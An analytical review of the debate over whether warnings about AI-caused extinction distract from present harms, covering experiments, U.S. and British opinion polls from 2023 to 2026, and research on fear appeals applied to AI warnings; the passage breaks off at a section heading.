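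In June the journal *Nature* took the critics' side in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors thought that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Price treats that as the most risk anyone should accept from a technology that threatens the species, and argues that *Nature*'s editors could not know that the danger from AI was so small.

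Price is right that they had no grounds for dismissing it. But many other dangers would also meet a threshold of one in ten million, so we can't use it to decide how to divide limited time among them, or to determine whether talking about extinction makes people neglect other harms.

The critics also disagreed about how the distraction would affect policy. *Nature* warned that it could lead to too little regulation, while Lewis of CSIS feared too much. Lewis thought laws inspired by exaggerated fear would stifle economies and hurt poorer people most. Lewis's main example is the fear of unemployment caused by AI, one of the near-term concerns that other critics wanted people to take more seriously.

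### What would count as distraction

The distraction claim is older than 2023. Jaron Lanier made a version of it in 2014, and researchers interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories of superintelligence might draw attention from pressing current issues. The claim is true if people pay less attention to present harms than they would have if nobody had talked about extinction. That requires attention to be limited, and people to shift it to extinction from present harms rather than from other topics, such as sport or celebrity news.

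Suppose a newspaper runs ten articles a month about the risks of AI, eight of them on present harms. After the Statement it runs thirty, fifteen on present harms and fifteen on extinction. The share on present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but their number has nearly doubled. Whether the extinction warnings distracted from present harms depends on how many articles the paper would have run on those harms without the warnings. If the success of ChatGPT would have raised the number to 25 anyway, the warnings displaced ten articles. If it would have raised the number only to 12, the warnings added three.

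Richards and colleagues make the most careful case that attention is limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy each other in deciding what to think about. Rules written with superintelligence in mind may also work badly for other purposes. For instance, limits on publishing AI models might keep a dangerous one from spreading, but they could also make the industry less open and protect monopolies. Ng argued that if regulators spend time on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, which no nuclear power has publicly considered allowing, they have less time for privacy and antitrust.

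Richards and colleagues add that putting extinction first may hamper work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Limited attention doesn't support this claim, because each subject would take attention from the other. They could defend the claim by showing that work on present harms also protects us from extinction. Some of it probably does, such as research on detecting manipulation, but research prompted by fear of extinction could also help with present harms.

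### Testing it on 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Each experiment had different participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

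One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

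The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
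|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

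The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, though only one rise was significant. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

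The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harm in Study 2, which just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and is some evidence of distraction. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a small rise. This weakens the evidence for distraction but does not rule it out, because the published figures for Study 3 are still consistent with a true drop of up to about 0.2 points. The designs also differed, since participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind and those in Study 3 rated all of them.

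This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence on the other half of the claim, that attention is limited. Participants can rate both dangers ten out of ten, because a high rating for one doesn't require a lower rating for the other. The first two studies also asked for rankings, which do force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their main test on the ratings. The comparison with the control group also doesn't capture what happens when a newspaper replaces an article about biased hiring software with one about extinction, because the newspaper's readers miss the first article, whereas the control group had missed nothing. And participants answered straight after reading, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do.

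Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's account of the work, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Later message tests fit this result, although they were not designed to check it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health, and that campaigns centred on extinction had not mobilised people for long. If extinction holds people's attention less than these harms do, warnings about it are unlikely to distract people from them.

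### Legislators, funders and companies

A survey of the public can't show how warnings affect people who have to divide limited time or money. A parliamentary committee that spends its one free week on superintelligence can't spend it on deepfakes. A foundation that moves a million dollars from studies of bias to studies of takeover has a million less for bias, even if its staff still worry about both. Legislators and funders also listen to lobbyists, donors and colleagues, who may influence them more than any headline.

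Swoboda and colleagues examine this institutional version of the argument. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they are not neutral, but they explain their reasoning clearly enough for readers to check it. As they reconstruct the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI, all of which distracts from present harms.

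They find little evidence for most of these effects. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is enough to explain both the investment and the fear. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they did so by playing down risks. Companies still respond to public embarrassment. Google took its Gemini image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Politicians also kept working on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

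Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or grew, and that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding. This rules out a collapse of interest in present harms but not distraction, since interest might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias out of training data might do nothing to prevent a takeover, so a funder worried only about takeover would not pay for it.

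The critics' evidence has a similar gap, because it shows that warnings about extinction gained attention, but not that they drew it away from present harms. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, argue that the subject is already shaping policy. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Statement's warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. Bengio later chaired one of the groups drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety helped to draft the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Bareis and colleagues also count Andreessen among those who helped to make existential risk central to American policy, even though he had dismissed the fear as a moral panic.

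The clearest case of a limited agenda is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, criticised the summit's idea of safety for leaving out harms that AI systems had already caused. People had lost state benefits, and refugees had been denied asylum because their testimony was mistranslated. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a climate summit likewise puts global warming ahead of habitat loss. The comparison would be stronger if present harms from AI had their own summit, as biodiversity does. The emphasis had changed by 2025, when the Paris summit gave much more room to jobs and to AI in the public interest.

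A House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee named cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorism and disinformation, but it did not rule out a catastrophe.

Protections against present harms can also be lost for reasons unrelated to extinction warnings. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI because he thought it held back American companies. This ended both its measures against bias and its requirement that companies report safety tests of their most powerful models. An administration that wanted fewer rules set back work on both kinds of harm, which gives some support to the argument in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) that people should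 talk about both.

By September 2026, researchers had still not settled whether the warnings were a distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI obscure documented harms. The review accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators as an open question. Committee calendars and grant records would be better evidence of those effects than opinion surveys, because they show how limited time and money were divided between issues.

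## 2023 to 2026: what surveys show about public fear of AI

By autumn 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI worried them, and a third saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction. Yet early that summer few voters had ranked AI among their most important issues, and people who use AI often tend to worry about it more than people who never use it. So people are worried, but they are not behaving as if they were panicking.

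Pollsters measure how many people agree that AI could threaten humanity, how many think this is likely, how many rank it high among their concerns, and how many do something about it. These measures are easy to confuse, but their results differ greatly. Most of the available figures are American and may not hold elsewhere.

### From 27% to 73%

Between October 2025 and October 2026, the share of Americans who seemed to fear that AI would end humanity ranged from 27% to 73% across polls. Much of the difference comes from how the questions were worded.

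The highest figure, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. It asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Three weeks later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported an ABC/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll that asked people to rate the possible risks of AI's growth. Only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction.

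Concern is unlikely to have fallen by 40 points in three weeks. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen, but would probably not call the risk high. If you count only the people who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned, the gap shrinks from 40 points to five.

Two other polls on whether the outcome was likely also got different results. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said it was "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of registered voters in which only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Polling registered voters rather than all adults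 may explain a little of the difference. "Destroy humanity" is also vaguer than "go extinct", and could include a ruined civilisation with survivors.

In a September Politico poll, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). In the same poll, 17% were "almost certain", and 22% thought the risk was very small or absent. The headline, from the technology site Futurism, makes the same mistake as Cantril by treating a milder answer as terror.

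| Poll | Date | Sample | What people said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico | September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | At least a "moderate" chance that it could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
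| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Very or somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Released 21 October 2026 | Adults nationwide | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

Some survey questions also include a condition that people leave out when they repeat the result. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". People who expect good safeguards can agree with this without being afraid. The institute campaigns for such safeguards, so it had an interest in the result.

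An older YouGov poll suggests that "likely" shouldn't be taken too literally in these surveys. It asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% of Americans called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. Presumably a quarter of the population doesn't really expect aliens to wipe us out, so many people seem to use "somewhat likely" for anything they can't rule out, especially when their answer has no consequences for them.

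### Is the public more pessimistic than the experts?

In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group of researchers in the survey was asked about the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI, and their median estimate was 10%. This narrower outcome can't be more probable than the broader one, so even experts' estimates depend partly on how the question is worded.

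Superforecasters were much less worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, their median estimate was a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while participating AI specialists gave 3%. These two figures cover only extinction by 2100, so one would expect them to be somewhat lower than the researchers' 5%. All three estimates predate the rapid progress of the past two years, which superforecasters underestimated more than AI experts did.

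Anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than not is far more pessimistic than the typical researcher. But the ABC figure of 33% may include many people who roughly agree with the researchers, because a small chance of death can still be a high risk. A surgeon, for example, would surely call an operation high-risk if it had a 5% chance of killing a healthy patient.

The public's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college-educated Americans for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, their median estimate was 5%. When it asked for odds instead and gave examples of rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, the median fell to about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Most people evidently have no particular probability in mind and base their answer on cues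 in the question. We therefore can't say confidently that the public as a whole overestimates the danger. Overestimation is clearest among people who are almost certain of doom, since very few experts are.

### Expecting extinction and worrying about something else

In The Argument's poll, just 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

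Voters who said that AI would probably wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a priority. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI in their top two, so about 2% did both. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 ÷ 27). About 4% of all voters ranked AI in their top two but did not think extinction likely, which is 5% to 6% of the remaining voters (4 ÷ 73). Both percentages are rough because the underlying figures are rounded.

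The Argument's director of political data, Lakshya Jain, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. The same poll offers some support for this, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where people already have the most contact with AI. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it might take a crisis to make the issue more salient.

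Other explanations are possible. Some people may not really believe what they told the pollster. Others may believe it but see nothing that they or their representatives could do about it, so they reasonably vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries. The poll can't distinguish between these groups, which would probably respond very differently to another warning.

The issue may have become more important to the public since June. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But respondents did not have to choose between priorities. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also considered environmental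 harm and economic growth highly important.

People tend to worry less about extinction than about nearer dangers from AI. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

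### What frightened people do

YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI, although only 23% used it regularly. If people were panicking about AI, many would probably avoid it. Most of the uses YouGov recorded in June 2025 were mundane, such as looking up the answer to a question (48% of Americans) or amusing themselves (31%). In the Yahoo News poll, where most people thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

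People who often use AI are more likely to fear it than people who never do. In YouGov's poll about the nine causes of extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Similarly, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 in which 36% of all adults and 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI had this concern. Familiarity may make people worry, or people who find AI impressive may be more inclined both to use it and to fear it. Either way, the figures count against the idea that the fear comes mainly from people who have never tried AI.

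One survey shows people using AI less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 adults how often they used it. From February–March to June–July, the share who never used it rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. These changes are probably too large to be sampling error. They could reflect fear, but also disappointment with AI, dislike of it or the summer holidays. They also came before the September warnings.

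The policies people want from their government are also fairly moderate. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but they want to slow development, not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause. That figure may be higher than Quinnipiac's 30% because people who would have preferred a slowdown chose a pause as the closest option.

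The most visible political resistance is to data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI needs. ABC News reports that about two-thirds of Americans oppose building more of them, and even more oppose having one in their own community. Ortutay and Sanders mention that the subject featured in major races before the midterm elections. People may oppose a data centre because they expect AI to kill everyone, or because they worry about electricity bills or noise.

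People also judge AI less harshly when asked about its effect on them personally. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 49% said it was bad for them personally and 50% said it was good.

### Did September 2026 change anyone's mind?

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that spread around the world, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Polls taken before and after could show whether these events frightened people, but only if they used the same question. Our World in Data points out that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare.

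Quinnipiac University Poll offers one fairly good comparison. On 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The March poll also found that people were using AI more while viewing it more negatively. The question about harm covers only daily life, though, so it might not capture a new fear of extinction.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares polls from 2023 and September 2026. The share of liberals who were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The polls were three years apart, so the change can't all be attributed to September 2026. The rise may also not have been steady. In late 2024, 36% of all adults were concerned, a lower share than among either liberals or conservatives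 in 2023, which suggests that concern fell after the first wave of extinction warnings and then recovered.

The best available baseline from shortly before September is a YouGov survey reported in March 2026. It is less exact because it asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. Of those surveyed, 41% were concerned and 45% were not.

YouGov did find rising concern in September. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of 18 to 21 September. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also described growing worry during a week of warnings.

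But views of AI had already been getting worse. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), an August report for the Pew Research Center, found that young adults' concern was still rising, along with worry about jobs. Gallup reports that 79% of Americans in 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among people aged 18 to 29, the figure rose from 62% to 75%.

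Pew surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, and Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that more of them than before were worried AI was moving too fast. A rise in concern about the environment and education came from young adults. Warnings of a takeover don't explain well why more people fear that AI will harm schools. On education and the environment, at least, people were more likely responding to what they saw around them.

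Opinion had not recovered by December 2026. Reuters and Ipsos found that 52% of Americans agreed that AI was bad for humanity, up from 47% in August 2025, according to Newpost.gr's *ΗΠΑ* (2026). The change over those 16 months was modest, and other events happened in between, including recent technical failures that disrupted email and grounded flights for hours. Of the Americans surveyed, 58% thought AI had probably played a part in those failures.

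Attitudes toward AI became more negative during 2026. The trend started before September and had not reversed three months later. It is unclear how much the September warnings added. To detect a brief spike in fear of extinction, researchers would want answers to the same question from August, late September and December, but none of these comparisons includes all three.

Politics may now also be shaping people's answers. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in the December poll 60% of Democrats but 47% of Republicans thought AI was bad for humanity. Clearer Thinking studied 16 worries about AI and found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern, and its statistical model explained only 8% of the variation between people. YouGov's figures suggest that political alignment may be starting to matter, at least for worry about extinction.

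### Worry and distress

These results don't show how many people are suffering. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults in the spring which words described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical", but a cautious person may not be distressed. To measure anxiety as a clinician would, researchers have to ask how often people have been unable to stop worrying over a period such as the past two weeks, and whether the worry has made it harder to work, sleep or look after themselves.

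The poll that came closest to measuring how many people worry about AI every day is from April 2023. Rethink Priorities, a research group in San Francisco, surveyed more than 2,000 American adults, and about seven in ten said they worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. The number who worry every day may be considerably higher in September 2026, since the poll is more than three years old and predates the extinction statement of May 2023.

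Alkhalifah and colleagues (2024) reported much more alarming results in a psychiatric journal. Their paper, *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia online. In connection with advances in AI, 96% reported fear of death, 93% anxiety about meaninglessness and 79% a sense of emptiness. These numbers are unlikely to reflect clinical distress across a whole population, which hospitals and employers would have noticed. The sample was small, and people who feel strongly about AI may have been more likely to respond. Participants were also responding to statements about death and meaning, which trouble many people who never think about AI. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how much of the anxiety came from AI, let alone from warnings about it.

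Better studies of public fear of AI could ask the kinds of questions used in research on climate change. In 2021, Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 56% agreed that humanity was doomed, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change negatively affected their daily lives. This survey has weaknesses too, since it relied on self-reports and could not diagnose anyone. But it asked separately about people's pessimism and its effect on their daily lives, which most of the AI polls don't do.

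Some people are probably seriously distressed about the possibility of human extinction from AI, and a poll of a thousand adults could easily miss them. If one adult in 500 were affected, the poll would include about two of them. The same rate across the United States would mean more than half a million people. That would be a good reason to study the problem properly, but it would not amount to mass hysteria.

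### The five criteria of a moral panic

Concern about AI has risen in the Pew, Gallup and Reuters/Ipsos surveys, which meets Goode and Ben-Yehuda's first criterion. However, the rise in concern about extinction seems to be mostly among liberals.

**Hostility.** The public distrusts AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in their leaders, including 45% who had none. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 46% had a negative opinion of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and 16% a positive one, though a smuggling and espionage scandal had recently put him in the news. But many people who distrust these companies still use their products. Only 26% of those in the Politico poll thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, so many people apparently distrust the companies in general but think they are sincere about this danger. This falls short of treating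 them as folk devils, so the criterion is at best partly met.

Surveys show a consensus that AI needs rules, but not that AI is bad. A Quinnipiac University poll found 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes similarly large majorities in favour of protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. However, 42% of Americans told ABC's pollsters that AI was good for society, and two-thirds did not see a high risk of extinction. Support for rules does not by itself indicate panic, since people also want rules for aircraft and medicines without panicking about them.

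**Disproportionality.** Whether public fear is disproportionate depends on how large the danger is. Even at the superforecasters' 0.38%, the expected death toll is around 30 million. Only 6% of voters put such a danger among their top two issues, so it is hard to call the public overwrought. If the danger is negligible, even that is too much attention. The public can also overestimate the danger while giving it too little attention. The 17% who are almost certain that AI could wipe us out may well be too pessimistic, if they mean that it will, while voters as a whole give the subject less attention than the researchers' estimates would justify.

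Moral panics are volatile, meaning that they erupt suddenly and soon subside. Concern about extinction may have dipped in 2024, which fits this pattern a little, but it returned. Broader worry about AI has grown through 2026, though three months after September it is too early to be sure whether it will last. If the worry disappears in 2027 even though AI keeps improving and nobody has made it safer, the label "panic" will look more reasonable than it does now.

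## 2024 to 2026: how the wording of a warning changes what people do

Most voters who think AI will probably wipe out humanity don't rank it among their top two issues, perhaps because they can't see what they could do about it. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly with health warnings, and found that frightening messages tend to work better when they also tell people how to avoid the danger. Tests of AI warnings are much newer, and many are small or were run by campaigners.

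### From fear to action or denial

The best-known explanation of how fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge the threat. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* divides this judgment into severity (how bad the harm would be) and susceptibility (how likely it is to reach them). If the threat seems small, they ignore the warning. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge efficacy, meaning whether the advice would work for them.

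People who think they can do something useful then try to control the danger by following the advice, while those who think they can't try to control their fear instead. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* describes this second response as reducing the threat in one's mind by resisting the message. People who respond this way may deny the danger, avoid the subject or decide that the speaker is manipulating them.

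Suppose a family reads a leaflet warning that radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, may be giving them lung cancer. They have a good reason to buy a test kit if the leaflet adds that a cheap one can measure the gas and a fan can remove it. If they read only that radon kills thousands of people a year, the easiest way to feel better is to throw the leaflet away.

There is no such kit for an AI takeover. The threat is as severe as any could be, but it is hard to say what a nurse or a bus driver should do about it. They can write to a politician or join a campaign, but one letter is unlikely to change what a company does, especially a foreign one. The model therefore predicts that many people who believe the warning will stop thinking about it.

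### What the health studies found

Early research suggested that strong fear makes a warning less effective. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students talks about dental hygiene that were mildly, moderately or very frightening. The mildest talk improved the habits of a net 36% of the students who heard it, compared with 8% for the most frightening one. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified: people stopped paying attention, turned against the speaker, or forgot the message and played down the threat.

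Most later experiments had better results. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and over 27,000 people (University of Illinois, *There is something to fear*, 2015). On average, the more frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the more frightening message would score higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

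Messages with efficacy statements, which told people how to protect themselves, had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without them. Albarracín said there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire". The meta-analysis therefore supports a mild version of Witte's model, in which efficacy makes a warning work better, but not the stronger version, in which fear without efficacy does more harm than good.

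Some researchers still think fear appeals are a mistake. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the latest version of this argument to Gerjo Kok and colleagues, who hold that frightening messages work only in very rare cases. One problem is that experiments measure what people think or intend more often than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 vaccination studies. Only one measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Individual messages can also backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. One such result doesn't outweigh an average of 248 samples, but it is a good reason to test a message before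 using it.

Climate change is a closer comparison than vaccination, because no individual can remove the danger. In July 2017 the journalist David Wallace-Wells published "The Uninhabitable Earth", a magazine article about the worst that warming might do. The climatologist Michael Mann and two co-authors replied in the *Washington Post* that doomsday scenarios were as harmful as denial, because they leave people feeling helpless. Others answered that people had been too calm for decades.

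Frightening posts may spread widely without getting people to do much. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues reported on an experiment that tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A text full of bad news increased sharing of climate information on social media the most, by about 12%. But none of the 11 methods got people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several reduced their effort.

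### Tests of warnings about AI

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published articles, one of which suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. The data fit a change in views about 147,000 times better than no change, but this figure measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size.

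The participants also had less faith that safety tests could prevent harm. If the packet caused this, it raised perceived threat and lowered perceived efficacy, which is the worst combination in Witte's model. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the later questions may have drawn more sceptical answers regardless of the packet. It was also unclear whether the participants became more worried about losing control of AI.

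In the main part of the experiment, which tested vocabulary, another 718 people read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions referred to how the models "think", and others to the mechanisms behind them. On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured no difference. In a single sitting, people seem to respond much more to what a text claims than to whether it makes a machine sound human. Critics of the 2023 pause letter, who objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds", may still be right that such phrases are inaccurate.

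Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested a much blunter warning. On 11 March, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and people who knew little about the arguments changed their estimates the most.

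| Prior knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row reflects only two experts who changed their minds. The audience as a whole was also unusual, since most people who attend a talk about a book with that title are already interested, and their average estimate was very high before Soares spoke. There was no control group, and Soares was one of the researchers. Another 40 people answered beforehand but not afterwards, and if the unpersuaded were more likely to skip the second survey, the true effect was smaller. Still, the bluntness didn't put off the newcomers who answered both times.

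A less friendly audience changed its views less. In AI Impacts' informal poll *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or take away most of its power, both before and after reading one argument for the danger. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by around 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round, when AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them.

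So a warning that works when nobody answers it may fail in a public debate. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, but Soares could reply to them. The poll's results are also noisy. Some people read a control statement that AI might contribute a lot to music production, which has nothing to do with extinction, and rated it among the most compelling arguments.

The argument from expert opinion, which said that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, did worst. A reader of the poll plausibly suggested that hearing "5%" may have reassured participants, whose initial estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. People who warn about AI often cite expert estimates to show that their fear is reasonable, but those estimates may be lower than the listener's own.

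Trippenbach and colleagues, who argue that campaigns should concentrate on nearer harms, compared 18 short messages in October 2025. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. The three about extinction came last on average, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked extinction fourth of the six themes.

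This method forces people to choose, which is closer to how politics works than rating every danger out of ten. But some theme has to come last even if all of them work, so the test can't show that extinction messages have no effect. It also relies on people to predict what would motivate them. Three messages are a small sample of what one could say about extinction. One odd line about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore" sharply lowered the average for mental health.

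### A real incident and a specific law

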